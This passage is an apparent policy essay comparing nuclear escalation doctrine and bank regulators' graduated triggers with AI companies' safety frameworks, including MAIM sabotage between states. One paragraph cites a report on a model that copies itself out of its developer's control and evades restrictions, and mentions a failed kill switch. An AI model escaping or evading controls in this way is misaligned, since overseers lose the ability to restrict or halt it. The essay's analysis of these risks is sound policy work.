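The Americans answered that Soviet leaders had already stopped believing in massive retaliation, so the threat had little credibility left to lose. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary from 1964 to 1970, later estimated that a 5% chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Soviet Union, but that the Europeans needed 95% to feel reassured. If he was right, a change of doctrine could badly shake the allies' confidence without tempting the Soviet Union to attack.

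This objection is also hard to reconcile with Ball's. If a limited war would almost certainly escalate out of control, an opponent has good reason to fear the first small battle, much as Schelling thought. If leaders could keep it limited, the Europeans were right to worry that the final step would never come. Someone who holds both objections has to add that Soviet leaders wrongly believed a war could stay limited, and so did not fear a real danger. That is possible, but a study of radars and command posts cannot establish what Soviet leaders believed.

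French practice has since become less strictly all-or-nothing. Gower notes that France supplements its missile submarines with air-launched missiles, which allow a "demonstration strike" before anything larger. He would prefer governments to keep only strategic weapons, as Britain does, and argues that a state weakens deterrence merely by considering how it would fight a nuclear war if deterrence failed.

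### The commitment trap

In the 1990s, American officials hinted that they might answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. The United States could not reply in kind because it had renounced both types of weapon. Officials called the policy "calculated ambiguity" because they did not specify the response. *The Commitment Trap* (Sagan, 2000) opposed it on the unusual ground that the threat might be believable.

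An attacker weighing such a threat would consider how much the United States had at stake, how much damage it would suffer from counter-attacks if it used nuclear weapons, its leader's general reputation, and whether the world would regard a nuclear reply as legitimate. Sagan argues that a new threat should change none of these, because everyone knows that leaders have reasons to exaggerate. But it does make backing down more damaging, since a president who has threatened nuclear retaliation and then does nothing will look weak at home and abroad. The attacker knows this, so the threat becomes more credible. If the attack comes anyway, the president is under pressure to use nuclear weapons in a case where he would otherwise have chosen not to, which Sagan calls the commitment trap.

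The probability of American nuclear use is the probability of an attack multiplied by the probability of a nuclear reply to it. Suppose that without a threat there is a 10% chance of a chemical attack and a 1% chance that the president would answer one with nuclear weapons, so the probability of nuclear use is 0.1%. If a threat cuts the chance of attack to 4% but raises the chance of a nuclear reply to 50%, the probability of nuclear use rises to 2%, which is twenty times as high. Whether the threat is worth making, given that it prevents more than half of the chemical attacks, depends on how much worse a nuclear reply would be than a chemical attack.

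A believable threat can fail to deter an attack. It may come after the attacker has committed itself. The attacker may also keep the attack small in the hope of staying below the threshold for retaliation, expect to remain anonymous, or try to blame a rival. A threat can even make an attack more likely. Sagan cites evidence that Saddam Hussein, fearing a nuclear strike on Baghdad during the 1991 Gulf War, authorized officers of a special unit in advance to use chemical and biological weapons if one occurred. A false report that Baghdad had been destroyed might then have triggered a chemical attack.

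Sagan's main historical case is the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962, President Kennedy publicly warned against Soviet offensive missiles in Cuba. After American intelligence found them in October, he told his advisers in a recorded meeting, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." Because he had spoken, he thought doing nothing would increase the danger. The recording is good evidence that Kennedy felt bound by his own words, but it does not show that they were decisive, since he had other reasons to act, including the effect on Berlin. He believed he had to respond, but he chose a naval blockade over an air attack, for which his staff had drafted a speech. Having a lesser option helped him act on his warning without attacking. However, in the broadcast announcing the blockade, he made a new commitment by promising a full retaliatory strike on the Soviet Union if any nuclear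 missile was launched from Cuba.

The Gulf War is harder to interpret. In a letter, President George H. W. Bush threatened Iraq with terrible consequences if it used chemical or biological weapons, although he had privately ruled out a nuclear reply. Iraq did not use them, and senior Iraqis later credited the nuclear threat. Sagan points out that they had reason to present themselves as victims of nuclear blackmail. Bush had also warned in the letter against terrorism and the destruction of Kuwait's oil installations, and Iraq went ahead with both. Because Iraq never tested the nuclear threat, Bush did not have to choose between carrying it out and backing down.

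Leaders can also back down from a threat. In 2012, President Obama described chemical weapons in Syria as a red line. After a sarin attack near Damascus the next year, he prepared air strikes but then agreed to a deal to remove Syria's declared stockpile. Critics said that he had damaged American credibility, which is the harm Sagan describes, but Obama evidently found that harm bearable.

Sagan recommended a firmer promise of conventional retaliation, so his argument supports preparing a smaller response that a leader could actually order rather than making threats that would be disastrous to carry out. It counts against low-yield nuclear weapons only if having them leads presidents to make nuclear threats more often.

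### The missing data

No country has fought a limited nuclear war with another nuclear power. The attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki are a poor guide, because Japan had no nuclear weapons and, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out, did not know such weapons existed until the United States used one. Since then there have been only a handful of crises in which nuclear use was even remotely plausible. Forecasters would need many uses and near misses to check whether their estimates were accurate.

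The absence of nuclear use since 1945 is weaker evidence than it seems. If ten independent crises of similar severity had all passed without nuclear use, the chance of it in each crisis could still have been as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Those crises would also provide no evidence about whether a war stays limited after the first nuclear explosion. There are no cases of that to study, so researchers have turned to simulated wars.

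### Proud Prophet and other war games

The best-known simulation is Proud Prophet, a secret American war game that began in June 1983. War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article by Frank Jones of the US Army War College, describes it in detail. Several hundred people took part over 12 days of round-the-clock play. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, and General John Vessey, the country's most senior officer, made the main American decisions through stand-ins so that the other players would not know they were involved. Thomas Schelling led the umpires. The American side followed NATO's strategy of flexible response, and a team of American officials and analysts played the Soviet side, using Soviet war plans as they understood them.

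The game began with a biological attack on Bonn. Warsaw Pact forces then invaded West Germany and used chemical weapons against NATO's air bases. When they began to break through, Weinberger ordered limited use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team replied in kind, and the front stabilised, but both sides moved on to larger weapons. They explained themselves over a hotline, but neither trusted the other. Attacks on military targets also damaged cities. Weinberger finally ordered the general nuclear response, NATO's last resort, and the game ended with half a billion dead.

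The blog post *Proud Prophet and how nuclear wars end* quotes a passage claiming that the players went through many scenarios, with and without China and Britain, and that every one ended in near-total destruction. But Jones describes a single sequence of events. The official report released by the Pentagon is so heavily redacted that the findings are missing, and Jones relied mainly on two participants' recollections and press reporting.

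Even if his account is accurate, Proud Prophet shows only what happened once. The Soviet team's refusal to stop after a limited strike reflects what American experts believed about Soviet behaviour, which may have been wrong. The American team was also following a doctrine whose next step was always a larger attack. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) points out that organisers almost never repeat such exercises from the same starting point and that umpires decide much of what happens, so nobody can tell which features produced the result. Proud Prophet is better evidence that officials who do not want a nuclear war can reach one through steps that each seem justified, and that direct communication may not prevent it. According to Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, Weinberger and Vessey abandoned several ideas afterwards, including early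 use of nuclear weapons.

NATO's Able Archer exercise that November also moved from limited to wider nuclear use. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2013) recounts that NATO's side asked for a limited strike on 8 November because it could not stop the conventional advance. The strike failed to end the attack, and a second round followed on 11 November. NATO was rehearsing its procedures, so the sequence is evidence of what planners expected, not of what an enemy would do. It is more telling that, outside the exercise, some Soviet forces were preparing for the possibility of an actual Western attack.

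In other games, played during the Cold War, senior American officials held back from nuclear attacks, according to declassified records studied in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018). They feared retaliation, worried about their reputations, or thought conventional weapons would work better. This supports the reply that leaders retain a choice, though many traditional games stopped at the first nuclear use and so could not show what followed.

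Game designers may also make nuclear use too easy, because a designer who wants to study nuclear war has to get the players into one. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, asks why nuclear weapons are used in scenarios but have not been used in practice since 1945, and suggests that scenarios leave out the political difficulty of using them.

### Experiments with low-yield weapons

To avoid the problem of one-off games, Reddie and Goldblum analysed 425 plays of the same online game, SIGNAL. Three players each ran an invented country for up to five rounds, scoring points for infrastructure, resources and territory kept. Two of them had nuclear weapons. In 209 games, their nuclear weapons were all high-yield, each destroying six cells of the map. In the other 216, they also had low-yield weapons that destroyed one cell, and weapons that disabled infrastructure with an electromagnetic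 pulse.

The published coefficients imply that players used nuclear weapons of some kind in about 73% of games, with or without the extra weapons. However, there were too few games to rule out a true rise or fall of about eight percentage points. Some players may have attacked in the last round because nobody could punish them afterwards. Excluding that round, players used nuclear weapons in about 61% of games when they had only high-yield weapons and 66% when they also had the extra ones, a gap that chance could easily explain.

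Reddie and Goldblum also asked 208 survey respondents to advise an imaginary leader through a dispute over a military base, a cyberattack and a nuclear threat. The difference was large in this survey.

| Respondents who recommended | With only high-yield weapons | With low-yield and pulse weapons too |
|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear use | 33% | 64% |
| High-yield nuclear use | 33% | 20% |
| Nuclear use as their first choice | 9% | 15% |

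These percentages are calculated from the study's regression results, and the gap in the last row could be due to chance. Smaller weapons seem to have replaced some large strikes and added a greater number of small ones. This fits the idea that people are more willing to use a less destructive weapon. But respondents could recommend as many options as they liked, and those with the wider arsenal had more nuclear options, which may explain part of the rise. Respondents also didn't face a live opponent, so the survey could not test whether the weapons would have deterred one.

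The two methods' results call for caution because people who only gave advice reacted strongly to the new weapons, while those who had to keep playing and face the consequences hardly reacted. The game can't substitute for a real crisis either, because its players, many of them recruited online, used nuclear weapons in nearly three quarters of games, and no government has done so in more than eighty years.

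*Testing the Firebreak* (2026) reports survey experiments with citizens of the nuclear-armed rivals India and Pakistan. Respondents found a threat to use low-yield weapons credible, but the threat did not necessarily make the crisis more stable. Many in both countries were willing to answer a low-yield strike with nuclear weapons, or to use them first. Not everyone wanted to retaliate, and vivid information about nuclear effects reduced the desire to do so among people who strongly favoured their own side. Public opinion may constrain leaders in a crisis, but surveys of the public are weak evidence of how leaders would act. Panda and Reddie (2026) note in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that experiments with language models as players have produced alarming headlines. Those experiments are even further removed from the decisions of governments.

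### The bombing of North Vietnam

Graduated pressure has been tried in conventional war. From March 1965 to November 1968, the United States bombed North Vietnam in a campaign called Rolling Thunder. President Johnson's administration started with targets in the south of the country and gradually moved towards Hanoi and Haiphong. It paused the bombing several times to invite negotiations, once for 37 days. The administration hoped that North Vietnam's leaders would stop supporting the war in the South to save what had not yet been destroyed.

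They kept sending more troops south, and the American commitment grew with each step, reaching nearly 500,000 troops by the end of 1967.

Many American commanders blamed the slow pace of the bombing. It gave North Vietnam time to disperse its fuel, repair its bridges and build strong air defences, and the pauses may have looked like weakness. They thought a heavy blow at the start would have worked better. Others thought bombing was the wrong tool at any speed. North Vietnam had little industry to lose and got its weapons from China and the Soviet Union, while communist forces in the South needed few supplies from outside. Scientists advising the Pentagon concluded in 1966 that the bombing had had no measurable direct effect on North Vietnam's ability to support the war. North Vietnam's leaders also cared more about the outcome than the United States did, so they could accept more punishment.

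The United States bombed North Vietnam more heavily in 1972, and a peace agreement followed in January 1973. This does not settle the dispute, because other conditions had also changed. By 1972 North Vietnam was fighting with tanks and artillery that needed a steady supply of fuel and ammunition, and the United States was asking for much less than it had before.

Johnson also held back because he wanted to avoid a war with China, which had intervened in Korea in 1950 when American forces approached its border. China sent North Vietnam anti-aircraft and engineering troops but never entered the ground war, so the limits may have helped to contain the conflict even though the pressure on Hanoi failed. The case is a better test of whether gradual punishment changes an opponent's mind than of whether nuclear powers can control a war between themselves, because North Vietnam could not strike American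 cities.

American officials had warning of where the steps might lead. According to the Hoover Institution, pre-war games predicted when the bombing would begin and when Marines would land at Da Nang. They also indicated that the war could require as many as 500,000 troops and would cause deep discontent at home. The administration still followed much the same path, and Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's war-gaming programme, calls the games "a huge historical puzzle".

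## Whether the nuclear objection applies to AI safety triggers

The United States bombed North Vietnam to change another government's decisions, and limited nuclear options have the same purpose. An AI company that limits access to its own model is instead restraining itself. The nuclear debate can still be instructive. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and concludes that such comparisons can be useful without close similarity. Hatz considers it a lesson in itself to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. It is also useful to learn which objections to a nuclear policy don't hold for AI.

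### Who holds back, and what the last step is

| Arrangement | Who must hold back | Who makes the threat | A limited step | The last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's flexible response | The Soviet Union | NATO | A local battle or a small nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
| A company's framework | The company | Nobody; the company makes a promise | Limited access or a smaller training run | A halt to training, internal use or release |
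| Frontier AI law | The company | A regulator | A fine or an order to restrict availability | A ban on the model |
| Sabotage between states | A rival state | Another state | A covert cyberattack on a training run | Attacks on many data centres, or a wider war |

Nuclear strategy and AI safety commitments differ most in their last step. In nuclear strategy that step is all-out war, which the strategy exists to prevent, so the strategy succeeds if the step is never taken. The last step in a safety commitment is a halt, the strongest protection a company can offer against its own model. If the model is dangerous enough to require a halt and the company never halts, the policy has failed.

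The limited steps differ in the same way. A small nuclear strike kills people, so anything that makes leaders more willing to order one is dangerous in itself. Limiting a model to vetted users protects people, though it disadvantages those who lose access, so it is mostly good if executives find the step easy to take. The danger is that the company limits access when it would otherwise have halted.

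In Reddie and Goldblum's survey, respondents with low-yield weapons were more likely to recommend some nuclear use but less likely to recommend a large strike. The drop in large strikes was desirable. If AI executives with graduated triggers behaved similarly, they would restrict more models but halt fewer, and the drop in halts would be undesirable.

### What survives of the four objections

The objection that small nuclear weapons are easier to use is an argument in favour of small AI restrictions, because a company can lift a mistaken restriction the next day, while nobody can take back a nuclear strike. Restrictions do cause harm. For example, a hospital's security team that loses access to a model may take longer to repair its systems. That harm is a reason to choose restrictions carefully, but it is much smaller than the harm from a nuclear explosion.

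Ball and Jervis doubted that a limited nuclear war would stay limited, largely because the other side would fire back while communications were failing. A company's restriction on its own model gives nobody a reason to retaliate. Ball's concern about fragile equipment still applies. A company can stop some workloads and continue others only if its controls work, and OpenAI's kill switch failed in September 2026. A capable model might also act as an opponent by evading the restriction. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, and finds that current frameworks lack triggers and responses for this. The developer cannot limit access to an escaped copy, so a partial restriction is a poor choice for a model that might be about to escape.

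The commitment trap is much less dangerous for a company than for a president. A president who carries out a nuclear threat to avoid looking weak may cause a catastrophe, while a company that halts only to keep its promise loses money and perhaps its lead, and can start again later. Sagan's remedy was to prepare a smaller response that a leader could reasonably order, which is an argument for intermediate steps in AI commitments.

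Companies also escape the trap easily, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its pause commitment. Many people had wanted that commitment because it would make changing course hard. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post about the revision, accepts that vague policies leave room for motivated reasoning but says rigid ones have a downside too. It proposes making it "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but the company would still judge whether its own reasons were bad.

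The European objection is the one that applies best to AI safety triggers. De Gaulle and others suspected that an ally that prepared so many milder responses would never take the final step. A company that prepares limited releases and partial pauses invites the same suspicion about its promise to halt. The suspicion is more serious for AI, because a dangerous model does not become safer when people believe its developer would halt. NATO's threat could protect Europe even if it was a bluff, as long as Soviet leaders thought it might be real.

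Vague wording makes substitution easier. Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, promises safety measures if a risk passes a "red-line", including "delaying or pausing development in the worst case". Stelling and colleagues gave its pause policy 25%, partly because it does not specify what would force a pause or what mitigation would be sufficient. Magic could choose a milder measure every time without breaking its word. Magic also promises that if its models exceed certain benchmark scores before it has adequate tests for dangerous capabilities, it will halt further development until the tests are ready. This promise is much clearer and leaves little room for substitution because it specifies both the event and the response.

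NATO was deliberately vague about when it would use nuclear weapons, to make a potential aggressor uncertain and more cautious. An AI company both writes its safety framework and has to follow it, so vagueness in the framework gives the company more freedom instead.

### An invented example of substitution

Whether substitution outweighs the benefits of an extra option depends on how often each occurs. The following example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A company has a model that is dangerous with probability *p*. If the model is dangerous and the company proceeds, society suffers harm of 100, and the company bears half of it through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its own staff and property. A halt costs the company 20 and removes the risk. A restriction costs it 4 and removes 60% of the risk. The costs to society below include the company's.

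| Choice | Expected cost to the company | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 50*p* | 100*p* |
| Restrict | 4 + 20*p* | 4 + 40*p* |
| Halt | 20 | 20 |

If the company can only proceed or halt, it halts when *p* is above 0.40, because 50*p* is then more than 20. If the restriction is also available, the company proceeds when *p* is below about 0.13, restricts between 0.13 and 0.80, and halts only above 0.80.

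Suppose *p* is 0.30. Without the restriction, the company would have proceeded, at an expected cost to society of 30. With it, the cost is 16, so society gains 14. If *p* is 0.60, the company would have halted without the restriction, at a cost to society of 20. It now restricts instead, at a cost of 28, so society loses 8. The restriction helps society when *p* is between 0.13 and 0.40, where the company would otherwise have proceeded, and harms it when *p* is between 0.40 and 0.80, where the company would otherwise have halted.

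If all values of *p* are equally likely, the gain and the loss both average 3.2 per model, so they cancel. This balance depends on the chosen numbers, and changing one assumption at a time removes it.

| Assumption changed | Halts above, without the restriction | Restricts between, with it | Society's average gain | Society's average loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.13 and 0.80 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 0 |
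| Three in four models have *p* below 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.13 and 0.80 | 4.80 | 1.80 | +3.00 |
| Three in four models have *p* above 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.13 and 0.80 | 1.60 | 4.60 | −3.00 |
| Company bears 25% of the harm | 0.80 | 0.27 and 1 | 14.93 | 4.00 | +10.93 |
| Company bears 40% | 0.50 | 0.17 and 1 | 5.33 | 7.00 | −1.67 |
| Company bears 80% | 0.25 | 0.08 and 0.50 | 1.45 | 0.20 | +1.25 |
| Company bears all of it | 0.20 | 0.07 and 0.40 | 1.33 | 0 | +1.33 |
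| Rivals restore half of any risk removed | 0.80 | 0.27 and 1 | 6.40 | 0.40 | +6.00 |
| A law requires a halt above 0.20, but accepts a restriction instead | 0.20 | 0.13 and 0.80 | 1.20 | 3.20 | −2.00 |

The restriction is worth having if the evidence of danger is usually weak, meaning that *p* is usually low. Karnofsky's "grey zone" may not fit this description, though it seems to, because a company that has no idea whether its model is dangerous might reasonably put *p* near 0.5, and at that level the restriction replaces a halt.

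A company that bears more of the harm generally makes choices closer to those society would make, and one that bears all of it makes the same choices. But of the shares in the table, 40% gives the worst result. A company that bears 40% of the harm would halt whenever *p* was above 0.50, but it never halts once the restriction is available. A company that bears only a quarter of the harm would rarely have halted anyway, so the restriction replaces few halts. Substitution is therefore a particular risk with fairly careful companies, whose promises to halt were the most credible.

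Real companies probably bear well under half of the harm from a catastrophe, since they cannot lose more than they own. On this model, that favours the restriction as long as halting is voluntary. If a law already forces companies to halt, the model no longer favours the restriction, because a milder option would mostly replace halts that would have happened.

The row about rivals covers the case where a developer pauses alone. If less careful competitors would recreate half of the danger, a halt still gives up as much but protects less, so society prefers it to the restriction only when *p* is above 0.80.

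The restriction can also lead a company to prepare less. At a *p* of 0.50, a company facing a halt would pay up to 20 for safeguards that removed the danger, but only up to 14 if it could use the restriction instead.

A rule could allow the restriction only when *p* is below 0.40, which would keep the whole gain and avoid the loss. But someone has to estimate *p*, and a company that privately puts it at 0.60 would save 4 by reporting 0.39. Anthropic's staff felt similar pressure to conclude that models had not crossed a threshold.

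The example leaves out time. If the company uses a restricted period to run better tests, and halts if they go badly, it recovers part of the loss from substitution. The 60% figure also depends on the type of danger, because vetting customers would remove hardly any of the risk from a model that might do harm inside the company.

### Sabotage between states

No published work appears to apply flexible response to AI companies' frameworks. Iskander Rehman comes close in an article for the Modern War Institute, where he recommends Cold War writing on limited nuclear war, flexible targeting and graduated deterrence to people who work on AI. But he is concerned with stability between governments, and he warns readers to use this literature selectively.

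*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a forum post, applies a precedent from nuclear arms control to AI companies. The New START treaty gave the United States and Russia seven years to meet its main limits on warheads and launchers. The post proposes that AI developers similarly lengthen the time between frontier releases in small steps. No company would give up much of its position at once, and if an outsider refused to slow down, the others could shorten the intervals again. This restraint is gradual, but it does not depend on a model crossing a threshold.

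Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make the best-known comparison with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, and expect any state that fears a rival's attempt to build it to sabotage the project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Their escalation ladder has five levels:

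1. spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings;
2. covert sabotage, such as stealing weights, spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often;
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants;
4. physical attacks on the same targets;
5. attacks on many data centres, or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss the ladder openly so that neither side misreads an attack, and to build data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. They dismiss a voluntary halt at a danger threshold as unrealistic, because armed forces want the very capabilities that would trigger it. Without a way to verify a halt, each side would also suspect the other of continuing in secret.

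The nuclear objections apply almost unchanged to this ladder, because each step beyond spying harms an opponent who can strike back. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend developing more kinds of cyberattack so that states can avoid physical attacks. They note that some cyberattacks would leave few traces and cause little diplomatic trouble, but those qualities would also make an attack easier to order.

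Critics doubt that such attacks would stay limited. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that under the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear retaliation, in which case their threat to attack would not be believable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He and two colleagues at the research institute RAND had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other for a moment of danger that nobody can identify.

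That moment would be hard to identify because AI progress is gradual and mostly invisible from outside. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and Rehman expects no equivalent for superintelligence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, adds that superintelligence has no discrete threshold and that the capability gap between the two countries is what matters. A rival could therefore advance in steps too small to seem worth a war, like the opponent who takes one border district at a time.

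*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sees some value in a ladder. It gives the other side a chance to back down, lets the attacker find out whether mild measures are enough, and shows resolve. But in tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides continued at a slower pace. The essay reports no game in which sabotage stopped development, even when it included physical attacks. There were only a few games, and their designers had to guess how well sabotage works. Still, the outcome resembles substitution, since the players got used to the milder measures and never reached a halt.

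Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds, so it does not depend on surviving a first strike. They also argue that early, limited sabotage would show a rival that it had gone too far, and that a threat can work without a precise red line. For example, no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid, even though the United States has never specified exactly what would provoke a nuclear response. This defence of ambiguity is reasonable for threats against an opponent, but it does not apply to a company's promises about its own conduct.

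*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to explain why waiting is less safe in an AI race than in a nuclear standoff. Suppose a state considers a nuclear first strike that costs *I*. With probability π, it destroys the enemy's arsenal and wins a prize worth *V*. Otherwise it suffers retaliation that costs *D*. The strike is worthwhile only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

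If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize has to be worth more than 910 when π is 0.1, but only more than 102 when π is 0.5. When retaliation is nearly certain, neither side has much reason to attack, and both can safely wait. But in the AI race, a state that waits may have no way to retaliate against a winner, and it also suffers if the winner loses control of its AI.

This supports Karnofsky's doubts about pausing alone, but only if whoever gets there first dominates completely. Wildeford and Delaney question whether that would happen, partly because a country that is behind might steal the leader's model.

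Mazarr proposes that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects and that they invest in withstanding attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. Both would remove the harmful limited steps from the competition between states, but neither would prevent a company from restricting its own models.

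### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The company in the invented example chooses badly because it ignores half of the harm. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) makes a related political argument that draws on the history of nuclear safety instead of nuclear deterrence. The paper comes from the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies.

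Khlaaf and West's main example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave society's representatives to decide which ones to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies now decide for themselves which risks to accept and cite a race with China to justify looser limits. Starr and his colleagues developed their methods during an actual arms race, so Khlaaf and West consider competition a poor excuse. They also reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, because AI supports or automates decisions and is not itself a weapon.

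They contrast the companies' loosely worded goals with Safety Integrity Levels, a scale that engineers use for critical equipment. At the lowest of the four levels, a safety system may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it has to act, and at the highest, at most 0.01%. The invented company Alder, which wanted its filters to stop 99 of every 100 test attacks, would be on the border between the lowest two levels. The comparison is rough, since an attacker can keep trying until something works, but it shows how specific a standard can be.

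Khlaaf and West have good support on this point, because Stelling and colleagues found no measurable standard for misuse safeguards in any of twelve frameworks. Khlaaf and West's dismissal of dangerous capabilities as speculative is now harder to defend, since OpenAI's Astra has found unknown software flaws and turned them into working attacks. Cold War decisions about nuclear strategy were also less democratic than those about reactor safety, and NATO's plan for using nuclear weapons was classified.

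On their argument, a company can also avoid a halt by setting its threshold too high. This is harder to notice than replacing a halt with limited access, which is at least a visible action, because the company does nothing and its framework records no breach. A graduated trigger does not solve this by itself, because it gives the company several thresholds to set instead of one. In the invented example, if a public body set the thresholds and counted all of the harm, the company would have to restrict its model when *p* passed 0.07 and halt when *p* passed 0.40.

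## How graduated triggers have worked in other fields

Even if a public body set good thresholds for AI models, someone would still have to act when a company crossed one. American regulators have dealt with this problem for decades in banking, nuclear power and stock trading. In each field, the rules define several steps between normal operation and a full stop, and some of those steps take effect automatically.

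### Prompt corrective action in banking

Between 1980 and 1990, 1,020 American savings institutions failed, at a cost of about $100 billion to the fund that insured their deposits, and 1,315 banks closed or needed federal assistance. These figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Critics accused regulators of acting too late. Closing a bank brings immediate protests from its owners and borrowers, whereas a regulator that waits can hope the bank will recover, and the insurance fund pays if it doesn't.

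In 1991, Congress tried to curb this habit with a system called prompt corrective action. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* gives its purpose as resolving banks' problems at the least possible long-term loss to the insurance fund. Regulators sort banks into five categories by their capital, which is roughly what the owners would have left if the bank sold its assets and paid its debts. A bank with $100 million in assets and $95 million in debts has $5 million of capital, so its owners bear the first $5 million of losses before anyone else loses money.

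The leverage ratio compares capital with total assets, while the risk-based ratios give more weight to riskier assets. "Tier 1" and "common equity tier 1" are progressively narrower definitions of capital. The ratios below were in force in June 2026 and come from eCFR's *Capital measures and capital category definitions*.

| Category | Total risk-based | Tier 1 risk-based | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage | Mandatory action |
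|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | No payout to owners that would leave the bank undercapitalized |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | Same |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% | Plan to restore capital; limits on growth; approval needed for acquisitions, branches and new business |
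| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% | All of these, at least one further measure from a list, and approval for executives' bonuses and raises |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | – | – | – | Takeover, or a documented alternative, within 90 days |

A bank has to meet the minimum for every ratio to stay in one of the top two categories. If its leverage ratio is 3.5%, it is undercapitalized even if its other ratios are healthy. It then generally has 45 days to submit a plan, and the regulator has about 60 days to respond.

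The law gives the regulator some choice at each step but limits its freedom to do nothing. For a significantly undercapitalized bank, the regulator can choose from a list of measures that includes shrinking the bank, ending risky activities and dismissing directors. The regulator must make the bank raise capital or merge, restrict the bank's dealings with affiliated companies and cap the interest the bank pays on deposits, unless it determines that these measures would not help.

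When a bank falls to the lowest level, "critically undercapitalized," the regulator has 90 days to put a receiver or conservator in charge of it. The regulator can take a different action only if it documents why that would be better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, agrees. That decision expires after another 90 days unless the regulator makes it again. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized, on average, in the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it reached this level, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The only exception is for a solvent bank whose finances are improving, and the heads of the regulator and the FDIC must both certify that they do not expect it to fail.

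### The record from 2006 to 2010

Few banks failed in the decade after 1992, so the financial crisis that began in 2007 was the first serious test. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) concluded that the system had not prevented widespread losses to the insurance fund. From January 2006 to September 2010, 569 banks fell into the bottom three categories, and 270 of them failed. Another 223 were still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks at the end of the period, and 46 had dissolved with little or no loss to the fund. Only 30 had recovered enough to be open and off the list.

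All 270 failures cost the fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for 25 banks that failed without first falling into the bottom three categories. After adjusting for the banks' condition before they failed, GAO estimated that prompt corrective action reduced losses by one to three percentage points, a difference that chance could explain.

The main weakness was that the triggers depended on a bank's capital. Bad loans and poor management usually cause trouble for some time before they reduce capital, so regulators were responding late. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalized for no more than two quarters. GAO tested other indicators, including loan quality and access to cash, and found that they were important predictors of failure and better at identifying the 25 banks that the capital measure missed.

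The automatic steps came late because the measure that triggered them lagged. Regulators could have used their discretion to act earlier, and they often had the information to do so. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list, for over a year on average. But in many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or became undercapitalized.

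The comparison between failed banks probably understates the system's benefits. It leaves out banks that raised capital early to avoid crossing a threshold, and FDIC officials said banks often held extra capital for this reason. The top step, the 90-day rule, was useful even when it came too late to save a bank, because it gave state regulators a basis for closing the bank despite pressure to wait and gave possible buyers time to examine it, which led to higher bids.

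### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank grew from $56 billion in assets at the end of 2018 to $209 billion four years later. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. By the end of 2022, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity had lost over $15 billion in value, equivalent to 89% of its common equity tier 1 capital. But the bank had not sold them, so its capital ratios did not reflect the loss. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) puts the parent company's common equity tier 1 ratio at 12%, nearly twice what a bank needs to count as well capitalized.

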